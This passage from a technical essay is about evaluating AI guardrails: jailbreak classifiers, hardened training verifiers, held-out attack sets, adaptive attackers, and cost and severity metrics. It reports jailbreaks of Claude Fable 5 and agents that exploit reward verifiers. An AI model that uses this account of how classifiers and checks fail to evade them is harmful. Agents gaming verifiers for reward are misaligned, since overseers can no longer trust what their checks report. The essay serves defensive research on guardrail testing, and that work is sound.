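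The best method tested needed only one example of each attack strategy. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the familiar attacks (over 99%) and more than 15 on the variants (over 93%). But the variants used strategies from the filter's training data, so the experiment tested new instances of known families. The method also can't help against a new strategy until someone notices the first attack.

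OpenAI and other AI companies have since adopted similar routines for released models. Anthropic combines retraining with classifiers that are deliberately too broad, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects a problem, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations.

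Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that users got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rejected one researcher's public claim of a jailbreak, saying the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers.

Researchers at Amazon also found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on both models on June 12. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

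Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that this method got past the safeguards but argues that it did little harm. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument about how dangerous this jailbreak was, but it isn't evidence that the classifier generalises, because the classifier let through behaviour that Anthropic had set it to block.

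The two sides were partly arguing about different boundaries. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached the margin, or at most some ambiguous requests, but not the clearly harmful ones. Counting every request that gets past the classifier gives a higher attack success rate than counting only dangerous answers.

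A wide margin between the scores of harmful requests and the blocking threshold can protect against attack families that the developer has never seen. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9. If the classifier blocks everything above 0.5, a disguise has to lower the score by at least 0.4 to get through. If it blocks everything above 0.2, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 0.7, whatever trick it uses. The lower threshold also blocks legitimate requests that score between 0.2 and 0.5.

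Before redeploying the model on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how often the technique worked before, so we can't calculate a retained reduction. Anthropic also gives no figures for variations on the technique or for other attack families. The 99% figure is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the test on variants in *Rapid Response*, although it comes from a deployed system.

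Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. By June 30 nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks, which should bring it examples that its own attackers would miss.

### Blocking biology first and narrowing later

Anthropic used a much wider safety margin for biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Dangerous work can also look like ordinary research, since making some vaccines involves growing the pathogen they protect against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it for other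 uses and accepted that biology users would be frustrated.

A classifier that blocks a whole subject, such as biology, depends less on knowing the attacks. It only has to detect that a request is about biology, so a new disguise has to hide the subject as well as the harmful purpose. Blocking the subject should also help when an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, because each piece is still about biology. An attacker who can hide the subject completely might still get through.

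In August, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution (the written rules on what to allow and what to block), consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional research and drug development.

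The narrower classifier has to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology, which makes it easier for a disguised attack to get through. Suppose that in one day Fable 5 receives 100,000 legitimate biology questions and 100 attacks from families that Anthropic has never seen. If the broad block stops 95% of the legitimate questions and 99% of the attacks, it blocks 95,000 legitimate questions and lets one attack through. The narrower classifier, blocking 85% fewer legitimate questions, would block 14,250. If it catches 90% of the attacks, ten get through.

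Apart from the 85%, these numbers are invented. Anthropic has published the benefit to legitimate users but no detection rates for jailbreaks before and after the change. It says only that it verified the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests and research that could be used for harm. A leave-one-family-out test of both versions would show how much the change weakened protection against unfamiliar attacks.

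Blocking broadly at first still seems sensible when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, because Anthropic can restore access for wrongly blocked users but can't take back dangerous help the model has already given.

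## How should a held-out attack set be built and read?

A held-out attack set is useful only if its attacks differ from those used to build the patches in the way the developer wants to test. A developer who wants to know whether patches stop new exploit families has to leave whole families out when building them. Testing whether the patches hold against another model requires attacks generated by that model. Many evaluations instead split one collection of attacks at random, which tests neither kind of generalisation.

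### What each way of dividing the attacks measures

| Division | What the result measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random | New instances of known families | Near-copies can appear on both sides |
| By exploit family | Families that nobody used for patching | The missing family may closely resemble the others |
| By date | The mix of old and new attacks that arrived later | Someone has to sort the mix to explain a failure |
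| By attacking model | Attacks from a model that supplied no exploits | Stored attacks don't show how the model would adapt |
| By human or machine origin | Usually a new attacker and new families together | It is hard to tell which of the two mattered |

None of these splits tests what happens when the developer replaces the guarded model. That test requires running the same prompts on the old and new models.

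A developer who leaves an attack family out of training must also keep it out of the validation data used to choose thresholds and settings. Otherwise, the developer may tune the threshold to attacks that are supposed to be unknown. Nayan and colleagues took this precaution with AdvGuard.

Splitting attacks by date most closely matches the developer's real problem of stopping next month's attacks with this month's patches. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a collection from February to December 2023 and didn't update it afterwards. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers assume that the attackers didn't know about the detector, so attackers determined to evade it could presumably have made it fail sooner.

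Splitting attacks by date can still overstate generalisation, though, if the same attack families appear on both sides of the split. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors of network intrusions, where the same problem arises. One detector caught every known attack under a random split, and 99.5% when the researchers trained it on the earliest 70% of each family and tested it on the rest. When they left a whole family out of training, it caught only 70% to 76% of that family's attacks on average.

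*BrowseSafe++* (2026) has data that could be used for a better date split. It contains 30,552 distinct prompt injections from real web traffic between September 2025 and September 2026. Each is counted once and dated by its first appearance, so an old attack that reappears after the cutoff isn't counted as new. Some of these attacks were collected because a classifier flagged them, so the dataset probably underrepresents attacks that classifiers miss.

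*Beyond AUROC* includes a small comparison between attacking models. Some of its attacks are harmful requests that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 rewrote as persuasive arguments. The paper reports that, with Llama 2 as the guarded model, one detector caught 14 of GPT-3.5's 19 attacks and 30 of GPT-4's 44, but only 9 of Llama 2's 37. The detector also caught the smallest share of Llama 2's attacks on the other three guarded models. The samples are small and the three attackers may not have rewritten the same requests, but how easily a detector catches a technique can evidently depend on which model uses it.

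An evaluation can also combine different ways of separating training data from test data. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests detectors of attempts to extract private text from a chatbot. It uses three test sets: one with new private text and familiar attack templates, one with familiar text and new templates, and one with both new. A detector has learned particular attacks if detection falls only when the templates change, and has learned the subject matter if detection falls when only the private text changes.

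### Why a random split flatters the guardrail

Attacks come in clusters because people copy jailbreaks that work, and a program can turn one template into thousands of prompts. A random split puts members of the same cluster in both the training and the test data, so a guardrail can score well by recognising the cluster.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random splits with holding out whole datasets for classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. The chance of scoring a random attack below a random benign prompt therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

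Most of these datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to such shortcuts, because removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUC, and a large gap remained on datasets that mixed attacks with benign prompts.

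Holding out one dataset is still an easier test than holding out a whole family. When Fomin removed both datasets of plain harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy hardly changed for jailbreaks and indirect injections. Results also varied widely within a family. With one dataset held out at a time, the classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. A developer who held out only one of these would have had far too much or too little confidence in the classifier, so it is better to hold out several groups and report each separately.

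### Keeping copies out of the test set

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports possible leakage of test data into training data in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in security. Its researchers also deliberately added increasing shares of a test set to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. Scores rose almost linearly with the share leaked, so even a modest leak can inflate a result.

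Exact copies of training prompts are easy to remove from a test set, but prompts that share a template with them are harder to spot. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes two checks. One searches for any run of 13 consecutive words that a test prompt shares with the training data. The other uses a language model to find the training prompt closest in meaning, because two versions of the same jailbreak may have few words in common.

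A developer who knows where each attack came from can prevent many leaks between the training and test sets by grouping related attacks before splitting them. *PIDS-Bench* keeps prompts derived from the same original on one side of the split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) has 16 models answer every harmful question, so the same question recurs with different answers and attack techniques. It keeps all the rows for a question on one side. Otherwise, a classifier that judges whether answers are harmful could memorise the question instead.

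A large test set can also contain very little variety. One set of jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC* all made the same request and differed mainly in the text appended to it. When *Beyond AUROC* substituted 850 different requests, one detector still caught only 11% of the attacks on Llama 2 and under 1% on Llama 3. It caught 94% and 97% of the same requests without the appended text, which shows that this text, not the choice of request, was hiding the attacks.

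The fixer can learn about the test set indirectly. In the June verifier experiment, Zhong and colleagues took their 15 test strategies from other teams' reports that predated the hardening runs, and never showed them to the fixer. The October experiment used published exploits for Terminal Bench, but its KernelBench hints summarise exploits from preliminary hardening runs. Zeng and colleagues also let the KernelBench fixers read notes accumulated over earlier runs. Those fixers may therefore have already encountered the test exploits, so a low attack success rate with those hints is only weak evidence that the fixes would stop new exploits.

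### Reading detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Detection rates before and after a patch are comparable only if the classifier flags the same share of benign prompts both times. Otherwise, a patch that merely makes the classifier flag more prompts of all kinds can look as if it has generalised.

*Beyond AUROC* shows how much the detection rate can depend on the threshold. On Llama 2, the detector had an AUC of 0.942 for jailbreaks with appended text, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. A slightly lower threshold flagged 7.6% of benign prompts and caught every attack, because the attacks missed earlier had scored just below the original threshold. On Llama 3, the AUC was 0.918, but the detector caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts.

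The benign prompts used to set the threshold matter as well. *Beyond AUROC* tested the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained without any jailbreaks, first setting its threshold to flag 5% of curated benign prompts. At that threshold, the detector flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the guarded model. On Llama 2, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families. When the paper set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, that average fell to 57%.

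Developers can overfit to benign test prompts too. *PIDS-Bench* tests a common remedy for false alarms, which is to train the detector on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated them on prompts written in the same way, but many remained on harmless security-related prompts from public sources. One detector with an F1 score above 0.98 still blocked about a third of these public prompts. The benign half of a held-out set therefore needs prompts from a source that the developers haven't used.

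### What zero successes can show

An attack success rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attack succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Result | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
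|---|---|
| 0 successes in 3 | 63% |
| 0 successes in 15 | 18% |
| 0 successes in 49 | 5.9% |
| 0 successes in 133 | 2.2% |
| 0 successes in 299 | 1.0% |

In the June experiment, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 49 unaided attacks beat the final KernelBench verifier, but the true success rate could be as high as 5.9%. Since 76% of the same attacks worked before patching, the retained reduction is at least about 0.92 for this model on this task.

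Gemini also failed in all 133 attacks that used published strategies. These were nine tries at each of 15 strategies, minus two tries that produced no usable code. Counting all 133 separately lowers the limit to 2.2%, which is reasonable for further tries at those 15 strategies. But tries at the same strategy tend to fail together because the same check blocks them, so for a new strategy of the same general sort, we have closer to 15 observations and the limit is 18%.

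Even a count of 15 independent observations may be too generous. Eleven of the strategies attack the verifier's timing and checking process, three exploit statistical properties of a task's data, and one skips redundant steps in the calculation. If strategies within each family always succeeded or failed together, there would be only three observations and a limit of 63%. That is surely too pessimistic, since the eleven use quite different tricks, but because the limit depends on how strategies are grouped, a report should give the number of strategies and families as well as the number of attempts. Published strategies are also not a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

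The first row of the table applies to the loop's "robust" label, since three failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 independent attacks that all fail.

When a language model decides which attacks succeeded, a low but non-zero success rate may reflect the judge's errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The most accurate judge counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. If a judge had a similar error rate, a perfect guardrail would appear to have an attack success rate of around 5%. People should therefore check the apparent successes by hand, which is feasible when there are only a few.

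### Estimating how often new families will appear

Upper limits describe attacks like those already in the set. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next exploit will belong to a family nobody has seen yet. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

Suppose an attacker produces 60 exploits against one version of a verifier, and six families contain only a single exploit. The estimate is

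6 / 60 = 10%.

If we treat each of the 60 in turn as the last to arrive, six would be the first of their family, and the other 54 would belong to a family already on the list.

With 60 exploits the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at just under 0.62/n, where n is the number of exploits. For 60 exploits, that means a typical error of up to 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,500 exploits. The estimate also depends on how the exploits are sorted into families. If a reviewer decides that three of the six lone exploits belong to larger families, it drops from 10% to 5%.

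The method assumes independent draws from an unchanging source. An ordinary discover-and-patch loop breaks both assumptions, because each patch changes which exploits work and the hacker may read about its earlier failures before trying again. To use the estimate, a developer should freeze the guardrail, run many attempts that share no history, and sort the successes into families before patching.

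The Good–Turing estimate also applies only to the attacker and search method that produced the sample. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), which uses Good–Turing to decide where to search next, makes a separate estimate for each source. In the earlier example, all 60 of model A's exploits came from two large families, so the estimate is zero. That may have been correct for A, but 40 of model B's 70 successes against the same verifier came from a family that A had never used.

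Good–Turing is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop searching with a given model than for deciding whether the patches are ready for the next model. If the estimate is still 10%, more searching with the same model should turn up new families. If it is close to zero, a different model or better access to the guardrail will probably turn up more new families than another thousand attempts of the same kind. The estimate covers all unseen families together, so it doesn't show how dangerous any one of them would be.

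*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from cases that have never appeared to include those that have appeared too few times. For guardrails, this could measure how often an attack will come from a family with, say, fewer than five known examples. Patches for such families are more likely to be narrow.

### How an attack set goes stale

A guardrail can look strong against an old attack set because the attacks no longer suit the system. Zeng and colleagues' tests with the eight published exploits show this. The table gives success rates per attempt, with and without written descriptions of those exploits as hints, before and after the researchers separated the verifier from the agent's workspace. The loop had not yet made any patches.

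| Benchmark and attacker | Original, with hints | Original, no hints | Separated, with hints | Separated, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, Sol | 88.2% | 43.5% | 3.9% | 19.9% |
| Terminal Bench, Opus 5 | 95.4% | 69.9% | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 3.3% | 19.9% |
| SETA, Sol | 93.1% | 69.0% | 3.0% | 46.9% |
| SETA, Opus 5 | 98.7% | 90.1% | 39.1% | 62.8% |
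| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 71.2% | 7.3% | 63.2% |

On the original verifiers, the hints helped Sol and Opus 5 on both benchmarks. After separation, every attacker did better without them. On Terminal Bench, for example, Opus 5 succeeded 30.1% of the time without hints and 18.3% with them. The gap was largest for Sol on SETA, where a developer relying on the published exploits would have measured a 3% success rate, although the model could reach 47% without hints.

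Stored attacks can also stop working for reasons unrelated to any defence. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) re-runs 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against a small Llama model when its system prompt gave the date as 26 April 2026. When only that date changed, up to 32% of the reproduced successes failed. A developer who collected successful attacks, installed a useless patch and replayed them under another date could measure a retained reduction of 0.32. The developer can avoid this error by also replaying the attacks against the unpatched system at the same time, with identical settings, and using that result as the "before" rate.

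### A sealed set, a working set and a rule for retiring attacks

A developer can avoid many of these problems by keeping two sets of attacks, a working set and a sealed set. The fixer can read the working set and test every patch against all of it. Someone outside the patching team keeps the sealed set, runs it before important releases and reports only overall rates and counts. The sealed set should contain whole families of attacks, attacks from at least one model that the loop never uses, and some attacks devised by people.

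The working set has to keep old exploits because a patch for one family can weaken protection against others. *Beyond AUROC* replaced some of a detector's reference examples with ones resembling the jailbreaks it was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family didn't improve.

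The keeper should fix the sealed set, the threshold and the rule for counting successes before the test. *PIDS-Bench* publishes checksums, short codes that reveal any later change to its files. The keeper should also limit how often the developer can use the set to choose between versions. Suppose the keeper tests ten versions on 50 attacks each, and all ten have a true attack success rate of 10%. Any one version has an 11% chance of allowing two successes or fewer. If the results are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the developer may ship it believing its rate is 4% or lower. The keeper should therefore run a final test of the chosen version on attacks that played no part in the choice.

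An attack should leave the sealed set as soon as anyone who works on patches learns what it does or whether it succeeded. Closely related attacks should leave with it, since a patch for one may cover them all. The same should happen when an attack is published, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, later models can train on public tests. Retired attacks can move to the working set, where they still help catch patches that reopen an old weakness. An attack that no longer works even on the unpatched system belongs in an archive, because its failure gives no information about the patches.

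New attacks then replace the retired ones. The keeper should run both the old and new sets for one release. Otherwise, a rise in the success rate could mean that the guardrail has got worse or that the new attacks are harder.

Sealing attacks has a serious drawback, because it leaves known weaknesses open. If an exploit could cause real harm, the developer should patch the released guardrail at once and give up the test item. The developer can still test the method by running the loop on a private copy without that family of exploits, then attacking the copy with exploits from that family. This keeps users protected while measuring how well the loop's patches generalise, but the result applies only indirectly to the released guardrail.

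## How should a guardrail be tested against attackers who adapt to it?

Before release, developers should test a guardrail against attackers who can study its current version and change their attacks when it blocks them. Even a carefully sealed held-out set can't replace these attackers, because the people who wrote its attacks hadn't seen the latest patches. If a classifier blocks all 500 attacks in the set, the developer learns that the patches cover those attacks, but an adaptive attacker would reword a blocked request, keep whatever change helped, and so search for the gaps that the patches left.

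In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it may find it. They conclude that a defence must stop attacks that weren't designed to get around it, but that passing such a test is of "very limited utility" as evidence of robustness.

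### Defences that failed once someone attacked them properly

Researchers learned to test defences against adaptive attackers from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) covers nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Attacks designed for the individual defences got past seven of the nine.

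One of the seven closely resembles a discover-and-patch loop. Its developers trained an image classifier on one kind of attack, and it classified 80% of images correctly under that attack. Under a stronger attack designed to defeat the defence, accuracy fell to 30%. An older classifier, trained without the new defence but on stronger attacks, scored about 50%.

Developers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this kind of attack. That conclusion is now outdated, since language models can read a verifier's code and write exploits for it. But a developer's own adaptive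 test can still be too weak.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the defences, attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* provides an early measurement for AI agents. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published it in January 2025 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested an agent running on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known prompt injections much better than the previous version had. The strongest existing attack succeeded against this agent 11% of the time.

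They then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, using some of the benchmark's tasks and keeping others for the test. The best new attack succeeded on 81% of attempts. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the red-teamers hadn't used in developing them. So attacks can generalise too, and an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

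CAISI also repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. It reached only 80% because success varied widely between tasks, which a single overall rate doesn't show.

The largest recent comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model with its safety training removed generated the adaptive attacks. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

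| Type of attack | Uses feedback from the target | ASR, Opus 4.8 | ASR, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | No | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One-off persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Repeated rewriting | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| Branching search over many versions | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some of the harm categories. A developer who tested Fable 5 with fixed obfuscation alone would have measured a success rate less than a hundredth of the rate for branching search. The two attack types that use feedback made up less than a fifth of the attempts on each model but produced 76% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5.

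Part of branching search's advantage probably comes from writing new prompts for each request and trying several per attempt, whereas fixed obfuscation applies one ready-made disguise per attempt. Feedback doesn't explain the whole difference, because about half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, when it had little or no feedback to use.

Fable 5's lower rates under branching search also come mostly from answering less often. In the branching and persuasion tests, it answered 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among answered attempts, the search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8). Declining to answer is a good way to stop an attack, but it may also turn away legitimate users, and Franco didn't measure the benign pass rate.

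The study's results are better evidence about the models than about the full set of safeguards around them. The attacker saw only the text the models returned, and Franco didn't include production filters or monitoring, which would presumably stop some of these attacks. People have also checked only small samples of the judges' verdicts.

### When the attacker can read each patch

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, studied an attacker with much better information. AI agents took turns repairing and attacking five programs whose flaws had no public fix. The attacker could read each repair before responding to it, and each side continued from where it had left off. A verifier is an ordinary program, unlike most guardrails, so this setup is close to what happens when an agent can read a patched verifier.

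The experiment ran for 576 rounds. The main analysis covers the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and submitted changed code, and the attacker won 115 of them.

The attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program or had never fixed the flaw, so the 98% figure isn't the share of working repairs that attackers beat. In separate tests of seven agent systems, the average repair score was zero for two of the five programs, so many of the lost rounds probably began with a bad repair. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds closely enough to tell. In one, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the repair and found a way around it.

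The experiment therefore gives only a rough guide to how often successful repairs later failed. In 524 intervals between code changes, the original exploit had stopped working and the evaluators had tested at least one other. Another exploit worked in 92 of these intervals, or about 18%. That figure is imprecise because in some intervals the defender was halfway through a repair, and many intervals came from the same sessions. But a developer who replayed only the original exploit would have passed the code in all 524.

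Repairs needed testing even when the defender considered them complete. Heldt and colleagues checked 12 repairs of these programs that agents had described as complete, and 9 earned less than full marks.

### Specifying the attacker

Carlini and colleagues recommend stating a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a guardrail, this means specifying what counts as a break, what the attacker can see, what it learns from each attempt, what resources it can use and when it stops.

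An attacker's access can range from almost none to everything the developer has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only a model's output, those who also see its numerical scores, and those who have access to its internal workings. These categories and the conditions in the verifier experiments suggest the following levels.

| Access | Attacking a verifier | Attacking a jailbreak classifier |
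|---|---|---|
| Blind | Sees only the task | Sees only the chatbot's replies |
| Known exploits | Also has descriptions of published exploits | Also has published jailbreaks |
| Partial view | Also sees which checks failed | Also sees the harm score |
| Full access | Reads the verifier's code | Has the classifier itself and can run it privately |

The level can change the result more than the patches do, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench. Known exploits can also distract an attacker once the guardrail has changed, so it helps to test attackers with and without them.

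How much feedback an attacker gets is separate from how much it knows about the guardrail. An attacker who knows nothing about a classifier might still learn the outcome of each of a thousand tries. An agent in reinforcement learning gets feedback on every attempt through its reward, so a verifier used for training needs a test with feedback even if its code is secret. A chatbot's operator can limit feedback, even for an attacker who knows exactly how the classifier works, by suspending accounts that trigger too many blocks, and a realistic test should include that limit.

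The budget should state the number of attempts, the computing power or expert time, and the attacker model, since a change of attacker can affect the success rate. In a later round of Franco's study, which tested Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, one-off persuasion succeeded 7.63% of the time, up from 0.42%. But Franco had also switched to a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the increase. Running the old attacker against the new target as well would have separated the two effects.

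The developer should choose the stopping rule before the test, and the rule has to cover failure as well as success. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on about 100 requests and stops at the first that reaches 75%. If none does, the attacker goes through the whole pool of candidates, and the developer reports an upper limit on how common such jailbreaks could be instead of a rate of zero.

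Once these details are settled, a developer can make a claim about a guardrail that is specific enough for someone else to disprove. For example, the developer might say that a named model, given the verifier's code and the outcome of each attempt, broke no more than 5% of tasks in 50 attempts per task.

Patching a guardrail after an adaptive attack makes the attack's result out of date, because the attacker adapted to the earlier version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to measuring a model on its test data. The developer should therefore attack the guardrail as the last step before release, and attack it again if that leads to another patch.

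### Success rate or cost

An ASR at a fixed budget can hide large differences in the effort an attacker needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%.

One proposal is to plot the attack's success rate against the computation used and report how much the attacker needs to reach 50%. On one 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, three kinds of attack all reached 100% within ten steps, but the computation they needed to reach 50% ranged from about 9 trillion to about 59 trillion calculations per request.

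The two ways of reporting are closely related. *TRACE* (2026) derives the expected cost of one success as

cost per success = average cost per attempt / ASR.

If patching doesn't change the cost of an attempt, it multiplies the cost per success by

ASR(before patching) / ASR(after patching) = 1 / (1 − R),

where R is the retained reduction. In the earlier example, patching cut model A's ASR from 60% to 3% and model B's from 70% to 42%. At $2 per attempt, A's cost per success rises from $3.33 to $66.67, which is 20 times as much. B's rises from $2.86 to $4.76, or less than twice as much.

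FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, publishes a leaderboard showing how much it costs to find a reliable jailbreak for a model. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,200 to find one, if any exists.

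This is easier to interpret than a zero alone, but the $14,200 mainly reflects how hard FAR.AI searched. The same limit applies to Grok 4.5's biology result. The search found nothing there either, although Grok was the easiest model to break overall, so the result doesn't show that its biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

The price of jailbreaking the same safeguards also depends on what the attacker has to do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who goes through the candidates one by one and confirms that a jailbreak is reliable, and $954 without the cheap first screening.

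The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 combinations from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of these were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations.

A bigger limitation is that the leaderboard uses only attacks fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive to run at this scale, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The cost limits for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't apply to an attacker who adapts. Franco's branching search got harmful answers from Fable 5 to 393 requests, which shows how much a test with fixed attacks can leave out. This result is consistent with the leaderboard because Franco counted success on single requests, while FAR.AI looked for techniques that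 work on most of a domain.

The effort an attack takes can also be measured in expert time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An ASR based only on whether the experts eventually succeeded would be 100% both times and would not show this 42-fold increase in time.

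Security researchers disagree about whether a guardrail has improved if attacks on it still succeed but take more time or resources. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender can succeed by making attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have.

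The right test depends on whether the attacker has a reason to give up. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot spends money and time, loses accounts to suspension, and may give up or turn to a weaker model. An agent in reinforcement learning has no such reason to stop, since the developer supplies the computing power and rewards it for any exploit it finds. Making exploits harder to find will slow the agent down but won't deter it. For a verifier used in training, the developer should therefore care most about whether the agent can find any exploit over the whole training run.

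### How serious is a break?

Neither ASR nor cost measures how much harm a successful attack could do. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and an average over them gives each task equal weight.

After redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

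- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
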